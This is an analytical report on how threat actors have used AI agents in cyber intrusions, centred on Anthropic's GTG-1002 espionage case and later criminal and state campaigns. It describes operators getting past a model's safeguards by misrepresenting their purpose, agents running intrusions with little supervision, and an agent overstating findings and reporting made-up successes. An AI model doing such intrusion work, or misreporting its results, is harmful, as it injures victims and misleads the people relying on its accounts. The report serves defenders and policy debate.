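# AI agents in offensive cyber operations: who uses them, how reliable they are, and what they change for defenders

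## What is an AI agent, and what could it do in an intrusion?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The agent plans a step, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and chooses what to do next, until it reaches its goal or something stops it. Most agents do programming, research and office work. The loop also suits breaking into computer systems, because much of that work consists of typing a command, reading the output and deciding what to try next.

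In security, an intrusion is unauthorised access to a system, together with the steps that lead to it and follow from it. Threat actors are the people behind intrusions, whether lone criminals, gangs or state intelligence services. Since 2025 security companies and AI developers have described threat actors using agents. Their accounts vary widely in how much of the work agents did without a human and how often the agents failed. The field has moved so fast that a fair description from March 2026 could be out of date by November.

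### The agent loop and the harness

A language model on its own can only produce text. To act, it needs software around it, called a harness or scaffold. Suppose a company wants to know whether one of its old customer websites is still reachable. The harness gives the model this goal and a list of tools it may use. The model writes a request to look up the address. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows that the address now forwards to a different site. Nobody wrote an instruction for that case, but the model next requests a look at the different site, and the cycle repeats. On long jobs, the harness also has to save what the agent has found and feed it back later, because a model can take in only so much text at once.

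The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. In work on programming agents, Anthropic divided the job among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which together built whole applications over several hours. It reports that harness design substantially affects how well such long-running agents perform. An investigator who knows which model a threat actor used in an intrusion therefore knows only part of what the actor can do with it. If the model's developer closes the actor's account, the actor still has the harness and can try to connect it to another model.

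Practitioners kept mixing up the terms for AI agents and their parts, so Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote a glossary called *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and compared two developers' versions. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's are systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interacting with an environment, learning and adapting, autonomy, pursuing goals, and staying consistent over time. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent more simply, as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". His definition is more useful for discussing intrusions because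 it leaves open how independent the agent is, which is what people dispute about the reported cases.

### The stages of an intrusion

Accounts of intrusions usually divide them into stages, though a real intrusion may skip stages or return to earlier ones. On 6 March 2026 Microsoft published a survey of how threat actors were using AI at each stage. Most of the uses it described were ordinary use of a language model by a human operator.

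Before any break-in, the threat actor does reconnaissance to find out what systems the target has, which of them have known flaws, and who works there. Microsoft has seen threat actors use language models to research publicly reported flaws. North Korean groups have also used language models to study job advertisements so they could invent believable applicants.

An intruder may gain first access through a stolen password, a flaw that the owner hasn't fixed, or a phishing message, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. An intruder may also get hired. Jasper Sleet, Microsoft's name for a large North Korean operation, places remote IT workers in companies under false identities. AI helps with first access even without an agent. In *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), Microsoft reported that up to 54 percent of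 people click in phishing campaigns that use AI, compared with roughly 12 percent in more traditional ones.

The first machine a threat actor breaks into rarely holds what they came for, so they next spread through the network. They map the network, gain higher permissions, move to other machines and set up a way to return later. In March 2026 Microsoft compared AI's role in this stage to a research assistant who explains unfamiliar systems and interprets error messages. Humans still carried out the moves between machines, but AI helped them decide faster where to go.

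In the last stage of an intrusion, the attacker copies data out, encrypts it and demands a ransom, or destroys it. Attackers have used models to sort stolen files by sensitivity, to help set ransom amounts and to write ransom notes.

An agent's mistakes matter more at some stages of an intrusion than at others. Little happens if it misjudges a job advertisement or misfiles a stolen document. While it is spreading inside a network, however, each step depends on the result of the previous one, and a clumsy command can set off an alarm. Adapting well is most useful at this stage, which is also where a poor agent can most easily expose its user.

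### Agents compared with scanners, scripts and worms

Threat actors automated their work long before language models existed. A scanner checks systems for known flaws, a script runs a fixed series of commands, and a worm copies itself from machine to machine without human direction. The Morris worm spread across the early internet this way in 1988. Its author worried that administrators would fake an existing infection to keep it out, so he programmed it to install itself one time in seven even when a machine reported that it already had a copy. Copies accumulated until machines slowed drastically, and the worm's fixed rules gave it no way to detect this and copy itself less often.

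Unlike a simple automated tool, an agent has some ability to deal with results its maker didn't foresee. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a roboticist's essay on the difference between automatic and autonomous tools, compares an agent with an older website scanner. The scanner crawls the site and flags whatever matches a known pattern. The agent can pick out promising parts of the site, write its own tests for them and interpret the results. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) similarly defines automation as carrying out predefined rules and autonomy as making decisions in unpredictable conditions. For example, a script that expects a login page but meets a maintenance notice will either halt or continue as if the login page were there. A language model can process the notice like any other text, the kind of input it handles best.

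A script also has advantages over an agent, because it is fast, costs almost nothing and does the same thing every time. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, as Anthropic notes, and it can misread the notice. Threat actors therefore have good reasons to keep their scripts. They can also easily combine the two, because an agent can call a scanner as one of its tools or write a script and run it.

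Worms have run without a human for decades, so that ability alone is a poor test of what is new. A program that also changes its approach when its first attempt fails is newer.

### Advising, working under direction, running unattended

Reports of "AI attacks" cover at least three different uses, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. In the mildest, a model advises a human by answering questions, drafting messages or correcting code, and the human decides what to do with the output and does it. In the second, an agent carries out steps for an operator, the human who directs the intrusion. The operator picks the target, assigns the agent parts of the job, and approves or corrects what it does. In the third, the agent runs unattended. A human sets it up and starts it, and no human chooses or approves its steps after that.

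Mayoral-Vilches proposes a finer scale that follows the same order, with six levels borrowed from those for self-driving cars. Systems at the low end suggest a plan that humans carry out. Systems higher up execute whole attack sequences and need a human for unusual cases, and AI at the top level handles every security task in all conditions alone. In June 2025 he wrote that no system had reached the top level. An agent could fall well short of it and still run one kind of attack many times unattended.

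Mayoral-Vilches also shows that the word "autonomous" can be used loosely. XBOW is an AI system for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owners' permission to find flaws. It reached the top of a public ranking of flaw-finders, and its maker advertised it as fully autonomous, but the maker's security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. He considers a human to be in the loop if there is any point at which that human can say no. For intrusions, it helps to ask a narrower question: which steps between the start and the end did a human decide or approve? An operation's autonomy is how much of it ran without a human. Choosing the victims beforehand and reading the results the next morning don't change how much of the work in between was unattended.

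Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They rank agents by the user's role, which ranges from directing the work to only observing it. A careful spy service might approve every command of a very capable agent because it must avoid being noticed. A criminal with thousands of possible victims might let a mediocre agent attack them all unsupervised and not care about the failures.

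### Microsoft's judgement of March 2026

Microsoft's survey of 6 March 2026 was mostly about models that advise, with a short passage on agents near the end. It described agentic AI as systems that pursue an objective over time by planning steps, calling on tools, evaluating outcomes and adapting without constant prompting, which is the same loop described earlier. Microsoft judged that threat actors were experimenting with agents but not at scale, that reliability and operational risk were limiting their use, and that agents could make attackers' methods more adaptive and complicate detection and response as they matured. All three claims were reasonable at the time, and each needs a different kind of evidence to test it.

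The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026, from Google Threat Intelligence Group, supported the claim about scale. It reported that AI was making threat actors more productive, but still described early indicators and proofs of concept. However, "experimentation" understated some of what Microsoft had seen. Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, had used agentic tools to create fake company websites, set up remote infrastructure, and test and deploy malware. Five days after the survey came out, on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer called North Korean use of AI "pretty far beyond an experiment". He meant AI in general, and he added that the change was only starting. Microsoft also never said how many threat actors, victims or steps would amount to "scale", so the claim is imprecise. By May, however, Google Threat Intelligence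 Group was describing a move towards industrial-scale use of generative models by threat actors. In November, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google reported an attack with no human involved at any stage.

Microsoft published no measurements with its causal claim about what held threat actors back. The part about reliability is easy to believe, because agents act over many turns and Anthropic warns that their mistakes can compound. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success and the agent never corrects an error, a run of twenty steps succeeds only about 36% of the time. An agent that notices its errors and tries again will do better, so the real figure depends on how well it recovers.

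Low reliability also hurts some threat actors more than others. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that all of several attempts succeed, which matters for a product that customers rely on, from the chance that at least one does. If attempts are independent, an agent that gets into one target in ten has about an 88 percent chance of getting into at least one of twenty. That may be enough for a criminal who will take any victim, but not for a threat actor who wants one particular ministry. Operational risk, the chance that an attacker's own methods cause failure, exposure or loss of access, matters more in the second case because every failed attempt may warn the target.

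Slow adoption could also have organisational or personal causes. On the podcast, Schlomer suggested that North Korea's more bureaucratic, intelligence-focused groups may not be free to experiment with AI. His colleague, identified only as Vlad, wondered whether veteran malware authors might resist it out of pride in their craft. If they are right, a change of management might alter those groups' habits quickly, but better agents alone wouldn't.

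The remaining claim is a forecast about tradecraft, the habits, tools and techniques a threat actor uses to work and avoid getting caught. Defenders recognise many groups by what they repeat. Vlad described developing a "sixth sense" for a group's work after tracking it for long enough, and he expected that to become nearly useless if the group could change what its malware does and looks like three times a week. That is a serious worry for anyone who identifies attackers by their code, but it is less clear that it applies to everything else defenders watch. An intruder with new code still has to log in, move between machines and copy data out, and Microsoft's advice on phishing in the March survey was to emphasise behaviour and context rather than rely only on fixed features. Response, the work of shutting an intruder out and finding what they touched, could also get harder, because an agent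 that reads results can detect signs that someone is trying to remove it.

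## What did the first reported AI-run espionage campaign show?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main account of the campaign, reports that an AI agent did most of the hands-on work. The agent was Claude Code, a tool for programmers built on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002, short for Generative Threat Group 1002. The report came out nearly four months before Microsoft described threat actors' use of agents as experimentation. Security researchers disputed Anthropic's account from the start, partly because nearly all public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the spies used.

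### The extortion case that came first

Misuse of Claude had changed quickly in 2025. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the change in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March, attackers were copying text out of a chatbot to make malware and phishing messages. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to write scripts faster.

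Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code inside victims' networks. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but didn't encrypt anything. Claude Code looked for ways in, collected passwords, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic wrote that Claude Code made both strategic and tactical decisions, such as which data to take.

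Anthropic's descriptions of this extortion case don't quite agree. In August, Klein told The Verge, in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, when Anthropic compared the case with GTG-1002, it wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop". Both can be true if a person kept steering while the agent ran the commands. If so, the change between the two cases is less simple than Anthropic made it sound. GTG-1002's agents did more work between human instructions, but its operators seem to have kept more of the strategic choices than the extortionist did.

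### Targets, detection and attribution

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, when one of its automated systems flagged suspicious activity and human investigators took over. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath on 17 December 2025 that this was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November.

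GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, as Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and published neither an exact number nor any victim's name. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop, for example, opened its article by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

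Anthropic didn't explain the failures, so those numbers don't show how reliable the agent was. Some targets may have had good defences, Claude Code may have made mistakes, and the account bans may have cut some attempts short.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The company's November report didn't explain why, but Klein and Graham later gave some reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and its targets matched what Chinese intelligence would want. The operators kept office hours, broke for lunch, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, because anyone can fake them. Details of the infrastructure would be better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published them, and Klein told CyberScoop that he couldn't disclose everything. The Chinese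 embassy in the US denied involvement, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*.

Several people found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American product whose maker watches for abuse. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their place she would have built something in-house. She suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group chose an American model because it was the state of the art. His explanation is more likely, since the group took trouble to hide where it was connecting from.

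### Who did what at each stage

The operators first built a harness around Claude Code. It ran several Claude agents at once, connected them to ordinary security tools and recorded their findings so that work could resume days later. Klein said the harness was the hardest part of the system and took the most human labour. The operators also got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. After that, an operator could start the agents by entering a target and pressing a button.

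The table follows the stages in Anthropic's report.

| Stage | What Claude Code did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the harness |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems and looked for weak points at several targets in parallel | Set the direction and read the findings |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether it would work | Approved the move to a real attack |
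| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and keys, worked out what each one opened and used them to reach more systems | Reviewed the stolen credentials and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and what to keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote running notes on systems, credentials and stolen data | Used the notes to plan, and apparently passed access on to other teams |

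Anthropic reported how long Claude Code and the human operator each spent on two examples. In the first, Claude Code spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, preparing an attack, breaking in and exploring the system. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude Code spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review.

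*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of accounts it had banned, added detail in June 2026. It described an intrusion in which the agent entered through a flaw in a public web server, gathered keys from internal systems and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. The agent adapted its approach when it met infrastructure nobody had prepared it for. It then packaged tens of thousands of internal records, and a human directed the final download.

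The most telling detail is that the agents adapted, which sets them apart from ordinary scripts. A human directed the download, so GTG-1002 counts as an operation in which agents work under direction, even though they could run for hours without human input.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic claimed that Claude independently carried out about 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work, meaning hands-on steps such as scanning a network, trying passwords and sorting files, while humans supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The most quoted number from the case is a shortened version of this claim, that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

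Other versions of the claim soon appeared. In a shorter public post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had automated that share of the work that used to require humans, while his prepared statement said that Claude had automated that share of the campaign's tasks. These are different quantities, and the agent's share depends heavily on which one is measured. Measured by time in Anthropic's two examples, it is roughly between 86 and 99 percent. Measured only by decisions to go a step further, from looking to attacking or from searching to stealing, it is close to zero, because humans made those decisions.

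Anthropic put the number of such decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign. They determined who got attacked, whether an attack went ahead, how the group used stolen credentials and what data it took. An operator can choose a government ministry as a target in a few seconds, but that choice matters more than any amount of scanning. The percentage is therefore a fair indication of how much labour the group saved but a poor guide to who was in control.

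Anthropic's estimate that humans did 10 to 20 percent of the work may be too low. The Anthropic report cites the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, all of which come from Claude's own traffic. That traffic would show little of the work the operators did elsewhere, which could include building much of the harness or testing stolen passwords by hand.

The operation's speed alone can't show how much the agent was working out for itself. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a human to have entered each one. (Anthropic's public post at first said thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day.) Anthropic treated this pace as proof that the model was working autonomously, but a conventional scanner also sends requests faster than a person could.

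Klein described the campaign more modestly than the headlines did. He told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but that it still needed a human operator, which is why Anthropic had called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Graham gave the same estimate but called it preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't published how it was calculated. Still, one person supervising the work of ten probably describes what GTG-1002 gained better than any percentage does.

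### Results that Claude made up

The agent's reports to its operators were unreliable. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It listed passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it also reported successes that hadn't happened. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

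Anthropic published no error rate, so it is hard to say how large an obstacle the errors are. Its word "frequently" could mean one finding in three or one in twenty. Some errors are also easier to catch than others. A made-up password fails the first time someone tries it, but to recognise an inflated discovery, an operator has to know or find out what was already public.

The need for checking is hard to reconcile with the timings. In two to ten minutes, a person can read and approve a summary of several hours' work, but can hardly verify each claim in it. The operators may have done their checking at other times that Anthropic's examples leave out, in which case humans did more of the work than the examples suggest. Or they may often not have checked, and their approvals were closer to a formality. Anthropic's account is consistent with both possibilities, which imply quite different levels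 of human control.

### The dispute over the evidence

Critics complained most often that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which threat reports usually include. These are traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote the day after publication that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by The Stack, pointed out that readers couldn't learn which tools the group had used, what it had taken or who was at risk.

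Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham told Congress the same and said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers the charge that Anthropic kept useful information from everyone, but it doesn't help a hospital or small company without such an agreement, and it doesn't let outsiders check Anthropic's account. It also isn't obvious that secrecy was necessary. The Stack noted that a month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators with its report on a group it believed was linked to China and using language models.

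Anthropic seems to have moved towards the critics on this point. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has a section of indicators for a Russian espionage case. In June, Guru and colleagues added a fuller and more specific description of the agent's behaviour in GTG-1002, but it doesn't give defenders anything to search for.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had made things up, how often humans had stepped in and how reliable the output was. Her questions are better than the demand for indicators, because the answers would also help defenders prepare for other groups. Later material makes it clearer where humans stepped in and what kinds of errors Claude made, but Anthropic still hasn't said how often Claude made them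 or compared the agent with standard tools doing the same job.

That comparison bears on another complaint, that GTG-1002 did nothing new. Beaumont observed that its techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic agreed about the techniques. Its report says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools of the kind professional security testers use, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. Daniel Card, another security professional quoted by The Stack, said that many organisations can't set decent passwords or install updates, and that attackers already break into them with simple scripts. He is right that such organisations have more urgent problems than AI agents.

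The main disagreement is about whether AI coordination of an attack counts as something new. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the attacks were trivial but that he was worried by an AI largely coordinating them by itself. The June figures partly support him. Guru and colleagues matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to a standard list of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30, so the number of techniques doesn't explain what set this group apart. Guru and colleagues think it was the harness, which let the agent link one stage of the attack to the next.

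Anthropic also gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, 100 out of 100. That score deserves less weight because Anthropic designed the scoring system, and its formula adds points for using agentic coding tools such as Claude Code.

Some academics doubted the autonomy figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the operation looked like a hybrid, closer to "advanced automation than true autonomy", and that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. The details he found credible included the invented results and the small number of successful intrusions. Anthropic and the critics disagree less than it seems about whether the operation was a hybrid, since Anthropic's own table of who did what shows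 humans approving the main steps. But its public post invited the objection by calling the campaign a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". It is still unclear whether scripts would have done as well. The agent's response to unfamiliar systems, as described in June, is a reason to doubt that they would have, but that description also comes from Anthropic.

The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic was reporting on its own product. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would suppress open-source models. Meta released open models itself, so he had an interest too. The BBC said more mildly that AI and security companies both gain when people believe that attackers use AI, and noted that Anthropic had recommended AI for defence in the same post. Graham used his testimony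 to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

But much of what Anthropic disclosed was embarrassing. Its safeguards had failed, spies had used its product against governments, and the product had reported false results to the spies. A company inventing a story to advertise its model would probably have left out the false results. Graham also repeated the main claims under oath, which would have made inventing them riskier. Anthropic could still have exaggerated, especially in the loosely defined figure of 80 to 90 percent.

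Independent confirmation would be stronger evidence than any of these arguments, but little of it is public. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has an entry for the campaign and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Nearly every technique in the entry cites Anthropic's report, so the entry shows that MITRE found the account credible enough to catalogue, but adds no new evidence that the events took place. In September 2026, Anthropic said that the same way of operating had spread to every class of threat actor it investigated. This makes the original story easier to believe, though it too comes from Anthropic. A victim, or a government that had examined a victim's systems, could confirm much more.

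## Which threat actors have used agents since, and with what results?

By October 2026, suspected state groups, criminals and at least one lone activist had used agents to break into organisations. Some chose a few dozen targets, while one criminal operation attacked more than 1,200 websites. The systems they broke into ranged from a website that held only product-support information to the email of a national prosecutor's office.

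Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical of misuse. The groups used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Google and the security company NorForge have each described another campaign. NorForge's evidence helps with a problem left open by the dispute over GTG-1002, because an outside researcher watched the agents at work and some victims have confirmed the break-ins.

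### Suspected state groups

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 spied on governments, diplomats and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. One operator speaks Russian, and Anthropic says the group's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic also says its attribution agrees with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established Russian espionage group.

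Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that GTG-20006 had targeted, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The count covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, so it may include organisations the group never broke into. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which confuses targets with victims, as some coverage of GTG-1002 did.

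The confirmed results are serious. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including the prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed the design, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

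GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels so that it could reach people who were harder to attack directly. It could then steer guests towards malware for their phones and laptops, and it was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026, so Anthropic isn't the only source for this part of the account.

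GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. Agents built lists of people to phish, set up and ran the phishing systems, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Under an operator's direction, they also ran commands and collected passwords inside victims' networks, and they rebuilt malware that security products had detected. The operators stepped in mostly to revise the agents' written instructions, but a human made each targeting decision.

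It is harder to say whom GTG-10007 worked for. Anthropic describes a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, and identifies two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Thirteen of the group's agents ran on a schedule and collected public material that a Chinese intelligence service would want, such as military doctrine and defence reporting. But Anthropic names no government client, and the group's reconnaissance also covered more than a dozen companies inside China. This behaviour would fit either state contractors or students who hoped to become contractors.

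GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, health, finance and other fields, as well as several government agencies. In the three successes Anthropic describes, the group copied student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also says the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the Southeast Asian records. Agents may have retrieved those records with little human involvement, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

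The group put much of its effort into finding new flaws. Its agents examined the software of network appliances and security products around the clock, guessed where flaws might be, and tested those guesses on copies in a lab. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws unknown to the vendor, in one month. The group confirmed several unknown flaws in one major security product in its own lab. It also tried to break into appliances belonging to several governments, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of those attempts worked.

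### Criminals

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several clusters of suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials, and they had automated the search for them. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

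The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. After attacking an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

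The affiliates reached many more organisations by breaching online software providers, each of which stores data for many customers. One affiliate breached a provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attacker used Claude to understand a provider's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, and took data from thousands of customer organisations. GTG-50014's breaches are hard to count because this last case could be counted as one intrusion or as several thousand.

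Many of the operators didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave an agent a stolen credential and a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to explore and write whatever scripts it needed. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. When they found a victim's keys for AI services, they used these to run more attacks at the victim's expense. One stolen key supported about three weeks of attacks on other organisations, including a successful one on a French retail chain.

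ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before these cases, and Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of crime is older than AI. Some of the victims would probably have lost their data anyway. The three-hour and 34-hour timings are impressive, but Anthropic doesn't report alongside them how long the same people used to take, so the timings alone don't show how much time AI saved.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, initially attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The group then turned to the AI industry, where it tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing credentials, including keys for several companies' models. It used the stolen keys to continue its attacks.

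The group went on to attack roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one method with small changes for each target. It also ran unsupervised agents that tested websites for flaws and tried to exploit them. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed. Anthropic confirms that the group breached the first vendor but doesn't say how many of the roughly 30 others it breached. The campaign is therefore better evidence of how fast the group could attack than of how often it got in.

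According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026. The intruder then built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and written playbooks, and used them to scan for and collect credentials. The agents handled technical problems without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because they worked from inside the first victim's systems.

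The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that they belonged to third parties, so the first victim was mainly a base for attacking others. The six hours seem to exclude the original break-in, which happened before the intruder set up the agents. The number of credentials is also a poor guide to how many organisations lost them, since a single company can have thousands.

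### The campaign against more than 1,200 websites

The best view of criminals' agents at work came from control panels that the criminals had left open to anyone on the internet. In September 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported that attackers had used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Snorre Fagerland followed this up for NorForge and found that many people who ran Cairn had left its panels open (*Inside Cairn*, 2026). He judged more than 20 of them to be probably malicious, and could read what their owners had told the agents to do and what the agents had found.

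A Cairn user sets a starting point and a goal. The agents post each discovery to a shared board, decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal or have nothing left to try. The user can add hints to the board. Cairn can work on many kinds of problem, but these users had given it websites to break into.

Fourteen of the panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects between them, probably belonged to one Chinese-speaking operation. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) attributes it to a single hacker. Fagerland more cautiously describes a cluster of activity and at times a group. The panels could look much the same whether one person or several ran them.

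The campaign began on 25 September. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that by mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 online shops and other commercial sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and the agents appeared to run on Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours.

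Reuters reported that the agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Its journalist identified the victims by reviewing the Cairn records independently of Fagerland. However, the agents wrote much of the material in those records themselves, and GTG-1002's agents had reported successes that never happened.

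Only four of the 100 victims on the list acknowledged intrusions, but that is more outside confirmation than anyone has published for GTG-1002. SharkNinja confirmed that the hack had reached a standalone site containing only product-support information, according to Claims Journal. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The other two were smaller businesses. Cummins was still investigating a report about a website that an outside vendor ran for it, and the remaining victims didn't reply.

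It is still unclear how much harm the campaign did. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took. Fagerland thinks the operators wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems to make money from later. If he is right, a shop that had lost nothing by October could still lose its customers' card details afterwards.

The other exposed panels also appeared to belong to people who wanted money. One user stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity, but he noted that a state group would presumably know how to secure its control panel. Because his method only finds attackers who leave their panels exposed, it can't show that criminals use agents more than state groups do.

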